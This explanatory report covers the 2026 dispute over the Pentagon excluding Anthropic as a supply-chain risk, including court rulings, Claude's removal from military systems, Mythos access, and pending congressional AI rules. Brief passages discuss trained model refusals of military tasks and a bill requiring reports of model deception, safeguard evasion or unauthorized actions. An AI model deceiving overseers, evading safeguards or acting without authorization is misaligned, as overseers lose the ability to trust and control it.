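The National Law Review gives examples unrelated to AI safety. An online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" an agency access to its service, and a developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its program. An agency could now cite these standard features of commercial software as grounds for exclusion.

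FASCSA may not cover an accidental defect. The words "so as to" suggest that the supplier must intend the effect on the product, though not necessarily any harm. A developer that trains a model to refuse a task intends the refusal, but it doesn't intend a crash caused by a bug. If so, the CDC refusals are weak evidence even under the majority's definition, because Anthropic apparently didn't want them.

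Even if a supplier fits the definition, the agency head must decide to exclude it and make the required findings before it loses its contracts. But if nearly every software supplier fits the definition, it no longer protects them, and they depend on the agency head's restraint and on how closely judges examine the findings. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that agencies could use the law to coerce suppliers in contract negotiations.

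There is still a sensible argument for a broad law. If an air defense system doesn't fire at an incoming missile, the crew is in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle, so an agency has good reason to worry about both. It could deal with the principled supplier by changing its contracts, but that might take longer and miss some subcontractors. This argument does more to explain why the Pentagon would want such a power than to show that Congress granted it.

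### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, thought Congress had not granted that power. CCIA quotes her as writing that FASCSA covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" by "nefarious actors". Anthropic's training was neither subversive nor deceptive, because the company had told the Pentagon about it.

Henderson relied on a traditional rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. If a courthouse bans "guns, knives, explosives and other objects", most people would not think the ban covers umbrellas, although an umbrella is an object. Because "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean manipulation of a similar kind. She also found support in the records of how Congress passed the law.

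She argued that the majority's definition made the hostile words in the list redundant. Someone who sabotages a product also arranges or controls how it works, so if "manipulate" covers any such control, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malice.

The phrase "extract data" doesn't fit her reading perfectly, since ordinary software extracts data all the time and the phrase doesn't always suggest hostility. But next to "sabotage" it more naturally means stealing data. The majority's reading has a bigger problem, because it is hard to see why Congress would fill the definition with terms for spying and sabotage if it meant to include any supplier that controls its own product. The words "any person" don't resolve this, because they describe who can create the risk and not what that person must do.

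Henderson also worried about how the ruling would affect negotiations. Under it, a contractor that is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" the Pentagon considers unreasonable immediately becomes a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that such a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic had faced almost exactly that choice in February.

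According to CCIA, she addressed only the meaning of the statute. She read it as making the exclusion unlawful, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the Constitution.

### Urgency and the missing chance to respond

Katsas and Rao accepted that Hegseth could act immediately and hear from Anthropic afterward. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had "promptly notified" the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

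"Promptly" overstates how quickly Anthropic received the reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received Hegseth's written determination only on March 19, ten days after it had sued.

The majority considered any procedural failings harmless. Hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to a passage quoted in Anthropic's rehearing petition. Judge Lin had rejected much the same argument.

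The Pentagon's decision in June to keep the exclusion gives the majority some support, because by then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. But the decision is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done if he had heard Anthropic's explanation before committing himself. He had publicly called the exclusion final in February, and government lawyers were defending it in two courts, so he had strong reasons not to back down.

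The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's decision five weeks earlier that Hesai should have had advance notice. The urgency exception could explain part of the difference, but Congress can't waive a company's constitutional right to a fair process by statute. The government therefore needed a real reason to hurry as well as a statute that allowed it, and the majority accepted that it had such a reason.

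### Why the refusal didn't count as protected speech

The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", rather than for what it had said. The First Amendment protects Amodei's calls for stricter rules on AI, but a refusal to sell on a customer's terms is normally a business decision.

The National Law Review reports that the judges found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. They relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation from the Pentagon, and the two kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The exclusion came only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" clause.

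This is convincing about Anthropic's general campaigning, but less so about its public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. Michael listed that criticism in his March 2 memorandum among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat, so it is difficult to conclude that it played no part in the decision.

An easier argument for the government was that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic for the refusal alone. That is plausible for the FASCSA exclusion because it covers only the Pentagon's own work.

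Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, the Associated Press reported. The two statutes are worded differently, which explains why section 3252 didn't cover Anthropic while FASCSA, on his reading, did. The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Hegseth signed both designations on March 3 after the same dispute, but the California court found that he was punishing speech and the Washington court found that he was not. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit.

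### Will the full court rehear the case?

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, which means before all its active judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists the petition's four complaints:

- The majority's reading of FASCSA "presumptively reaches every government contractor".
- Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements on notice and response.
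- The ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on due process.
- The judges ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation.

Appeals courts rarely rehear cases en banc. A majority of the active judges must vote for it, and they usually do so only if a ruling conflicts with precedent or raises an exceptionally important question. In its November 18 opposition, the government argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek.

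That is hard to believe, because in their April order the same judges called the questions novel and found almost no precedent. Their ruling is now the main judicial interpretation of a law that any agency head can use against a supplier. The government could fairly answer that agencies have hardly ever used the law. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls FASCSA "rarely used". If agencies continue to use it rarely, the full court could wait for another case before deciding how far the law reaches.

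Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when congressional records suggest that Congress had different threats in mind. He admits that such records don't settle a case. Many judges give them little weight, so Henderson's argument from the law's wording may persuade more of her colleagues.

Morse bases his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings for the executive branch. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, and the odds also depend on how many other such rulings the full court left alone. Henderson's dissent probably improves Anthropic's chances more than this history does, because the other judges could use it to decide the case narrowly, without ruling on the president's critics or the needs of a war.

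Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the court on October 20 to rehear the case, arguing partly that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In November a Trump-aligned think tank asked the court not to rehear it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings apply to every developer's models, so they are a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

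The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December. Even if the judges agreed to rehear the case, Hegseth's exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems would remain in force unless they also suspended it. If they refuse a rehearing, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

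## What did the ban change for the military, its contractors and Anthropic?

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, and used it in a war for most of that time. On October 5, 2026, it announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Contractors had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work but could keep it for other customers. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, but other parts of the government kept asking for its newest models.

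### Claude in the Iran war

Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By then Claude was "widely embedded in military and national security platforms", as Fortune (2026) put it. Amodei said he didn't want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and the Pentagon kept using Claude. A month later the military was using it extensively in the war, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

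People familiar with this work told the BBC that the Pentagon used Claude for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Analysts called up satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then used Claude and other language models to help with tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Defense One had described a smaller role, in which Claude coordinated Maven's other parts but did not directly recommend targets. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude identified possible targets and people or other software made the recommendations. Neither description includes the number of strikes Claude contributed to.

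### The moving deadline

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on August 27. In early March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which moved the deadline to about September 2. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities and create "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", CBS News reported. Officials were to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only Davies could grant exemptions, which were for mission-critical work. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many she granted.

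Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. It was almost identical to the first, except that she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The most likely explanation is Judge Lin's injunction, which took effect at about the same time. It blocked the section 3252 designation but left the FASCSA exclusion in force, so Davies may have needed a new order that relied only on FASCSA. If so, Anthropic's court victory gave the Pentagon almost four more weeks to remove Claude but didn't stop the removal.

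### Was Claude still in Maven in September?

On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems was complete. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

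Several people told the BBC, however, that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before its October 5 report, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as embedded in Maven. It is unclear from the report whether that week's use was through Maven, so Michael could be right if the remaining 10 percent was elsewhere.

Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult. Her account fits poorly with Michael's claim that Maven was the part finished early. Michael had an obvious interest in making the change look easy. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and the former officials among them may not have had current information. The Pentagon and Palantir could settle the question by publishing the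 date Maven last sent a request to Claude.

The October 5 announcement came about five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline but within days of the revised one. Using Claude on September 28 still complied with Davies' order.

### How the replacements compare

Michael said the transition had "been great", and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was defending a decision he had helped make, and he cited no tests. If Maven stopped using Claude months earlier, its users were comparing an old version of Claude with a new version of ChatGPT.

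An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent had the opposite experience, and can do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup rather than the replacement models. Staff couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect a model to their inboxes, and Claude would probably have been much less useful there too.

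Two people told the BBC that some military departments have adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. A former senior official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when Hegseth first gave the order.

### What contractors must do

The FASCSA exclusion bars companies from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on work for the Pentagon. They may still use Claude on work for anyone else, as the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 notes. Davies' order also covers everyday use, because it requires contractors to stop using all Anthropic products on work related to Pentagon contracts.

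Contractors also had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). In March Davies gave contracting officers, who manage the Pentagon's contracts, 30 days to notify companies. An expert quoted in the article expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because companies may struggle to prove that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

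Suppose a software company has 200 programmers, all of whom use Claude. Of these, 150 write scheduling software for airlines and 50 write maintenance software for the Air Force. The two products share a library of code for tracking spare parts.

| Use of Claude | Does the exclusion allow it? |
|---|---|
| The airline team writes scheduling software | Yes |
| The Air Force team writes maintenance software | No |
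| The Air Force team summarizes a progress report on its contract | No |
| The airline team improves the shared library, which then goes into the Air Force's software | Unclear |
| The Air Force's software keeps library code that Claude wrote in 2025 | Unclear |

There is little security reason to remove old code just because Claude wrote it. The Pentagon says it fears that Anthropic will change Claude or that Claude will refuse a task. Finished code runs without Claude, so neither would affect it, and the company using the code can inspect it line by line. But trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models.

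What the company has to do therefore depends on what it must certify. If it must certify that it uses no Anthropic product to perform the contract, it can move 50 programmers to another model and sign. Certifying that nothing in the software came from Claude would require searching years of code that may carry no record of which lines a model wrote. National Law Review advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses and to check the scope of a certification carefully. A company that knowingly makes a false certification to the government can face heavy penalties under the False Claims Act.

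The company may decide it is simpler to drop Claude for all 200 programmers than to separate the teams and track where shared code came from. Anthropic would then lose the airline work too, although the Pentagon has no authority over that work and says it isn't restricting it.

In the first weeks of the ban, when Hegseth's much broader announcement was still in force, defense contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that their members had to re-engineer.

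### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's direct loss was fairly small. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that it feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Nearly all of that would have had to come from other customers, such as defense contractors, civilian agencies and businesses afraid to be associated with a company the government had called a threat. Investors raised similar concerns.

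Anthropic's forecast was never tested, because Judge Lin blocked most of the ban within a month. The FASCSA exclusion has been in force since March, but it covers only Pentagon work. Anthropic made the forecast while asking a judge for protection, so it had strong reason to stress the worst case.

Refusing the Pentagon may also have brought Anthropic business. In denying the stay, the D.C. Circuit cited a March trade-press article suggesting that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years. The article appeared ten days after the ban, too early to show a lasting effect. The government also pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation rose afterward, but a fast-growing company can lose every Pentagon customer and still become more valuable. Measuring the ban's effect would require an estimate of how much Anthropic would have sold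 without it, and neither side has offered a convincing one.

### Why the government still wanted Mythos

On April 7, a day before the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. People can use this skill to protect computer systems or break into them. Anthropic briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access and free help securing critical software.

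Within days the White House was negotiating to use Mythos in federal agencies. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that the tools it was building could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

In May Michael said that the Pentagon was also deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, even as it hurried to stop using Anthropic's products, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. He called the model a "national security moment" but insisted that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor, MeriTalk reported. These positions are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic might secretly alter its models, it is particularly dangerous to give the government's software to a model that is good at finding flaws. Michael could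 answer that a short, supervised search for flaws is less risky than relying on Claude in combat, and that leaving the flaws for China to find would be worse.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly went further by having about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to help it use and adapt Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* attributes this to a Financial Times report. It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's staff were closer to secret operations than they ever seem to have been with Claude Gov, even though the Pentagon had called the company a risk. The work is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as a defensive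 tool, though it wouldn't break either of the two restrictions.

The government did temporarily cut off Mythos in June, for different reasons. Amazon and other companies had warned that people could bypass the safeguards on Mythos 5, a newer version, and officials reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access. The government told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 12, Anthropic shut off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its counterpart for the general public, for every customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Engadget, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Parts of the NSA also lost access that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5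 access after White House imposes limits*). By July 1, the government had lifted its export controls and Anthropic had restored both models (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

Officials still disagreed about the ban in the fall. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026). A few weeks later, Trump met Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great" and "fantastic". The following week, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

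### Which agencies may use Anthropic's models now

All agencies outside the Pentagon may use Claude because the FASCSA exclusion doesn't apply to them, and Judge Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order to drop Anthropic.

In September Anthropic added its Fable 5.1 model to Claude for Government. Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said any agency needing FedRAMP High could use it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. FedRAMP High is the government's strictest level of security approval for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Carlson also said Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, would be available on classified systems. The exclusion wouldn't prevent the CIA, for example, from using them there, because the CIA isn't part of the Pentagon.

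On November 30 Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work. It is open to public-sector security teams that apply and pass Anthropic's verification, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Approved customers can use it with data covered by the US arms export rules. Anthropic hadn't previously allowed that for Mythos in any of Amazon's cloud regions. The announcement doesn't list eligible agencies or mention an exception for the Pentagon, so Pentagon teams would presumably need an exemption from Davies' order.

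Anthropic supports its case with figures from users, which nobody else seems to have checked. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, told Anthropic that one analyst using an earlier Mythos model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. If that is typical, an agency that can't use Mythos loses a great deal unless a competitor's model performs as well.

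It isn't clear whether the NSA still uses Mythos. The Pentagon's October statement appears to cover the whole department, but the NSA had never confirmed using the model.

### How replaceable was Claude?

Early in the year, Claude seemed very hard to replace. Michael described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Some officials told Axios that Anthropic was a big reason the US was probably six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

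The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model in about seven months, during a war. It could do this because OpenAI and xAI had agreed to classified work by the end of February, and six more companies followed by May. Without a comparable alternative, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and using a weaker system.

Nobody has published what the change cost. The Pentagon had to test new models, connect them to Maven and retrain staff, and contractors paid for some of their own changes. "These things are not just plug and play", Kahn told the BBC. Michael now thinks relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its competitors.

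Anthropic had the most leverage during those seven months, when the Pentagon still needed Claude. But threatening to withdraw the model during a war would have proved Hegseth right about the danger the company posed as a supplier. Anthropic instead offered to help with the transition.

Mythos gave Anthropic a different kind of leverage because it offered officials something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. They found ways to work with the company, which probably helped repair its relations with the White House, but Anthropic did not get the two restrictions back into a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so if another one refuses its terms, it should be able to drop that supplier much faster than it dropped Claude.

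## What rules have Congress and the executive branch written?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not written either of Anthropic's two restrictions into law. The House and a Senate committee have approved different rules on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defense bill, but neither version appears to require a human decision on each attack, and negotiators don't seem to have published a final text. President Trump has moved faster, mainly to limit suppliers' power over the government. In June he ordered national security agencies to make sure no company can stop them from using an AI system they depend on.

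### Trump's June order

In January, Hegseth ordered his own staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The language binds a company only after the company signs a contract that includes it, as OpenAI, Google and xAI reportedly have.

Trump's order of June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Trump told them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. He left the wording of the clauses to the agencies, and the order doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use".

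An "any lawful use" clause takes away a company's right to object to a lawful use, whereas Trump's order targets a company's power to interfere. Read literally, the order is a bigger problem for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic, which couldn't interfere with Claude once it was on a classified network. OpenAI says it controls the filters on its classified service, and a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. The order's wording about government approval might allow this arrangement, since OpenAI says the Pentagon agreed to it. But that wording may apply only to modifications, not to preventing use.

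Refusals that a developer trains into a model are harder to classify. A model that refuses to summarize an intercepted message prevents a use in some sense, but its developer can't step in during an operation to stop the work.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and other critical work, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon's use of Mythos to find software flaws might qualify for an exception, although the FASCSA exclusion is a separate obstacle.

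The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to end contracts with AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The text is narrower than that, because asking for a limit during negotiations doesn't give a company the power to disable anything, and one refusal isn't a repeated pattern. But agencies will decide what counts as a pattern, and a supplier that saw what happened to Anthropic may well choose not to rely on the narrower reading.

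The order also bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil liberties language as "lip service". The criticism is fair on surveillance, because the order adds nothing to existing law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person under surveillance couldn't sue over a breach of it.

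Presidential orders are easy to replace. Trump's memorandum rescinded one that President Biden had signed less than two years earlier, in October 2024. Part of the new policy will be secret because Trump ordered a classified annex.

### What Congress already requires

Congress sets military policy mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, a bill it passes every year. So far it has used these acts mostly to find out what the Pentagon is doing with autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe three requirements, each added in a different year:

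- The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- Through 2029 it must report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
- When it waives the directive, it must tell the committees within 30 days, giving its reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last.

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this requirement has a gap, because the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if it keeps a waiver in place longer than it first expected.

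Last year's act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting tool for a small headquarters staff could fall below that number and still affect many attacks. The timetable is also slow. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, so by 2028 it may be assessing models it had not bought when Congress passed the requirement.

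### The Senate committee's rules on weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its 2027 defense policy bill, S. 4784, by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's AI rules. The committee largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it wants the law to set conditions on these weapons.

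The central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase already in the Pentagon's directive. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee then lists what the systems themselves must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
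- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets

The list makes the old standard more concrete, but it mostly describes the machine and doesn't specify how much thought a person must give to an attack. For example, the officer with 30 seconds to press a stop button before Claude strikes has a way to intervene, so the system could pass that test, and the Pentagon could still argue that the officer's judgment was "appropriate".

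The record-keeping rule could matter more in practice. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use the records to check which data had put the building on the target list and whether a language model had processed that data. Recording the "logic" of a model as opaque as Claude would be harder.

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't directly address waivers, so the waiver for urgent military needs might survive or might conflict with the new standards. If it survives, the deputy secretary could still use it to skip the senior review.

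The bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The only outright ban the Arms Control Association describes concerns nuclear weapons. The Pentagon could not use AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it could still use AI to choose nuclear targets.

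### The Senate's rules for suppliers

Section 1637 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would require the Pentagon to hold a competition for each purchase of an AI model. The Pentagon would also have to favor technology that works with several suppliers' products, unless this is infeasible or a danger to national security, and be able to move its data and software between suppliers without unreasonable cost. Suppliers would need permission to use government data to improve their commercial products. The section would neither protect nor forbid a developer's usage restrictions.

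These rules would still affect the argument over limits. Developers could ask for restrictions, but the Pentagon could more cheaply replace any that insisted on them. The committee wants to prevent the kind of dependence that gave Anthropic its leverage in 2025. Trump wants the same, and in June he ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up purchases of models from "multiple vendors".

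Another section would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about an acute risk to national security from their models, including one caused by a model's deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized actions. The Pentagon would then have a week to inform the armed services committees. A contractor that uses another company's model, as Palantir used Claude, might have to get the information from the developer.

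This reporting would help with the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes to a model, but it wouldn't help a developer find out whether the military is respecting its contract, because the supplier reports to the government about the model's behavior.

### The House bill

The House narrowly passed its own version, H.R. 8800, on July 22. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in Trump's order. The new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include a way to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

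Under this rule, the Pentagon would have to be able to name the commander responsible if an autonomous drone attacked a crowd. The rule would still allow commanders to let drones choose their own targets. The House would leave most of the other details to the Pentagon, while the Senate committee would write many of them into law.

If Congress enacted the House provision in December, the deadline would fall in December 2027. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operations by October 1, 2027, so the command could be running before the policy Congress asked for is ready.

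The House bill would also create a program to track faults and security weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee's draft included a plan to approve and install new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. None of these provisions would protect or bar a supplier's restrictions.

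### Bills that would go further

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced separate bills on military AI in the weeks before the Senate committee voted. The committee's text largely follows a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and its Republican majority accepted the text as part of the basic draft. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

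Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 would ban AI from both nuclear targeting and the decision to launch, but the committee left out the targeting ban. Members of both parties, including Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck, had already proposed a ban on AI launch decisions in 2023.

Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also introduced bills. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Yet surveillance is the issue on which Amodei objected to the law itself. The committee went into much more detail on weapons, for which the Pentagon already had a written policy.

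Some companies and advocates want Congress to act. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the "highest-risk military uses of AI", though which uses it means is an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called for strong protections in the defense bill.

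### Where the defense bill stands

The full Senate has not debated its committee's version. A vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget, so the vote wasn't about the AI rules.

House and Senate committee staff have been working out a compromise instead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's November 17 briefing, *Defense Readout* (2026), lists a proposed military command for drones and other autonomous systems among the unresolved differences. By early December, support for putting the command in the bill looked weak, but the Pentagon was planning to set it up anyway, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

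Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported in early December that the talks were in their final stage. Party leaders were considering combining the defense bill with one to fund the government, whose temporary funding runs out on December 11. Congress has to pass a funding bill, so combining the two would improve the defense bill's chances, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI rules stay in the final version.

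If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again. The separate bills expire then too.

### What the Democratic majorities can change

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Reed, who helped write the current Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and would oversee the next version. Adam Smith is in line to chair the House committee.

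Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and Senate Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on most bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any new AI laws uncertain. The 2028 defense bill would be Reed and Smith's best opportunity, because Trump is unlikely to want to go without a defense bill.

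They can investigate much sooner. Smith has said his committee's top priority will be overseeing the Pentagon, including "examining contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies", according to Greenberg Traurig. A committee chair with subpoena power could demand the classified AI agreements that Warren requested in July.

Trump made that harder on November 20. According to Crowell & Moring, he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. A signed contract would be hard to classify as a privileged communication. The emails and drafts behind it are more likely to be withheld, and they could show what each company was offered, which is what Warren asked. A committee could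 go to court for them, but that might take years.

### A limit in law and a limit in a contract

A ban on the Pentagon using AI "to compile profiles of people in the United States from bulk data" would have different effects depending on whether it was in a statute, a presidential order or one developer's contract.

| Question | Statute | Presidential order | One developer's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
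| Who can change it? | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | The president alone | Both parties; the Pentagon can also let it expire and buy elsewhere |
| Who can see it? | Everyone can read the text; details of its use may be secret | Everyone, except for classified parts | The parties; the public may see only extracts |
| Who can enforce it? | Congress, government auditors and sometimes the courts | The president and agency heads | The developer, if it learns of a breach |
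| Whom does it bind? | The Pentagon, whichever model it uses | The agencies it names | The parties, for that developer's model |

The last row matters most for the million phones because the agency could avoid a contract's limits by switching models, but a statute would cover every model, including one the Pentagon built itself.

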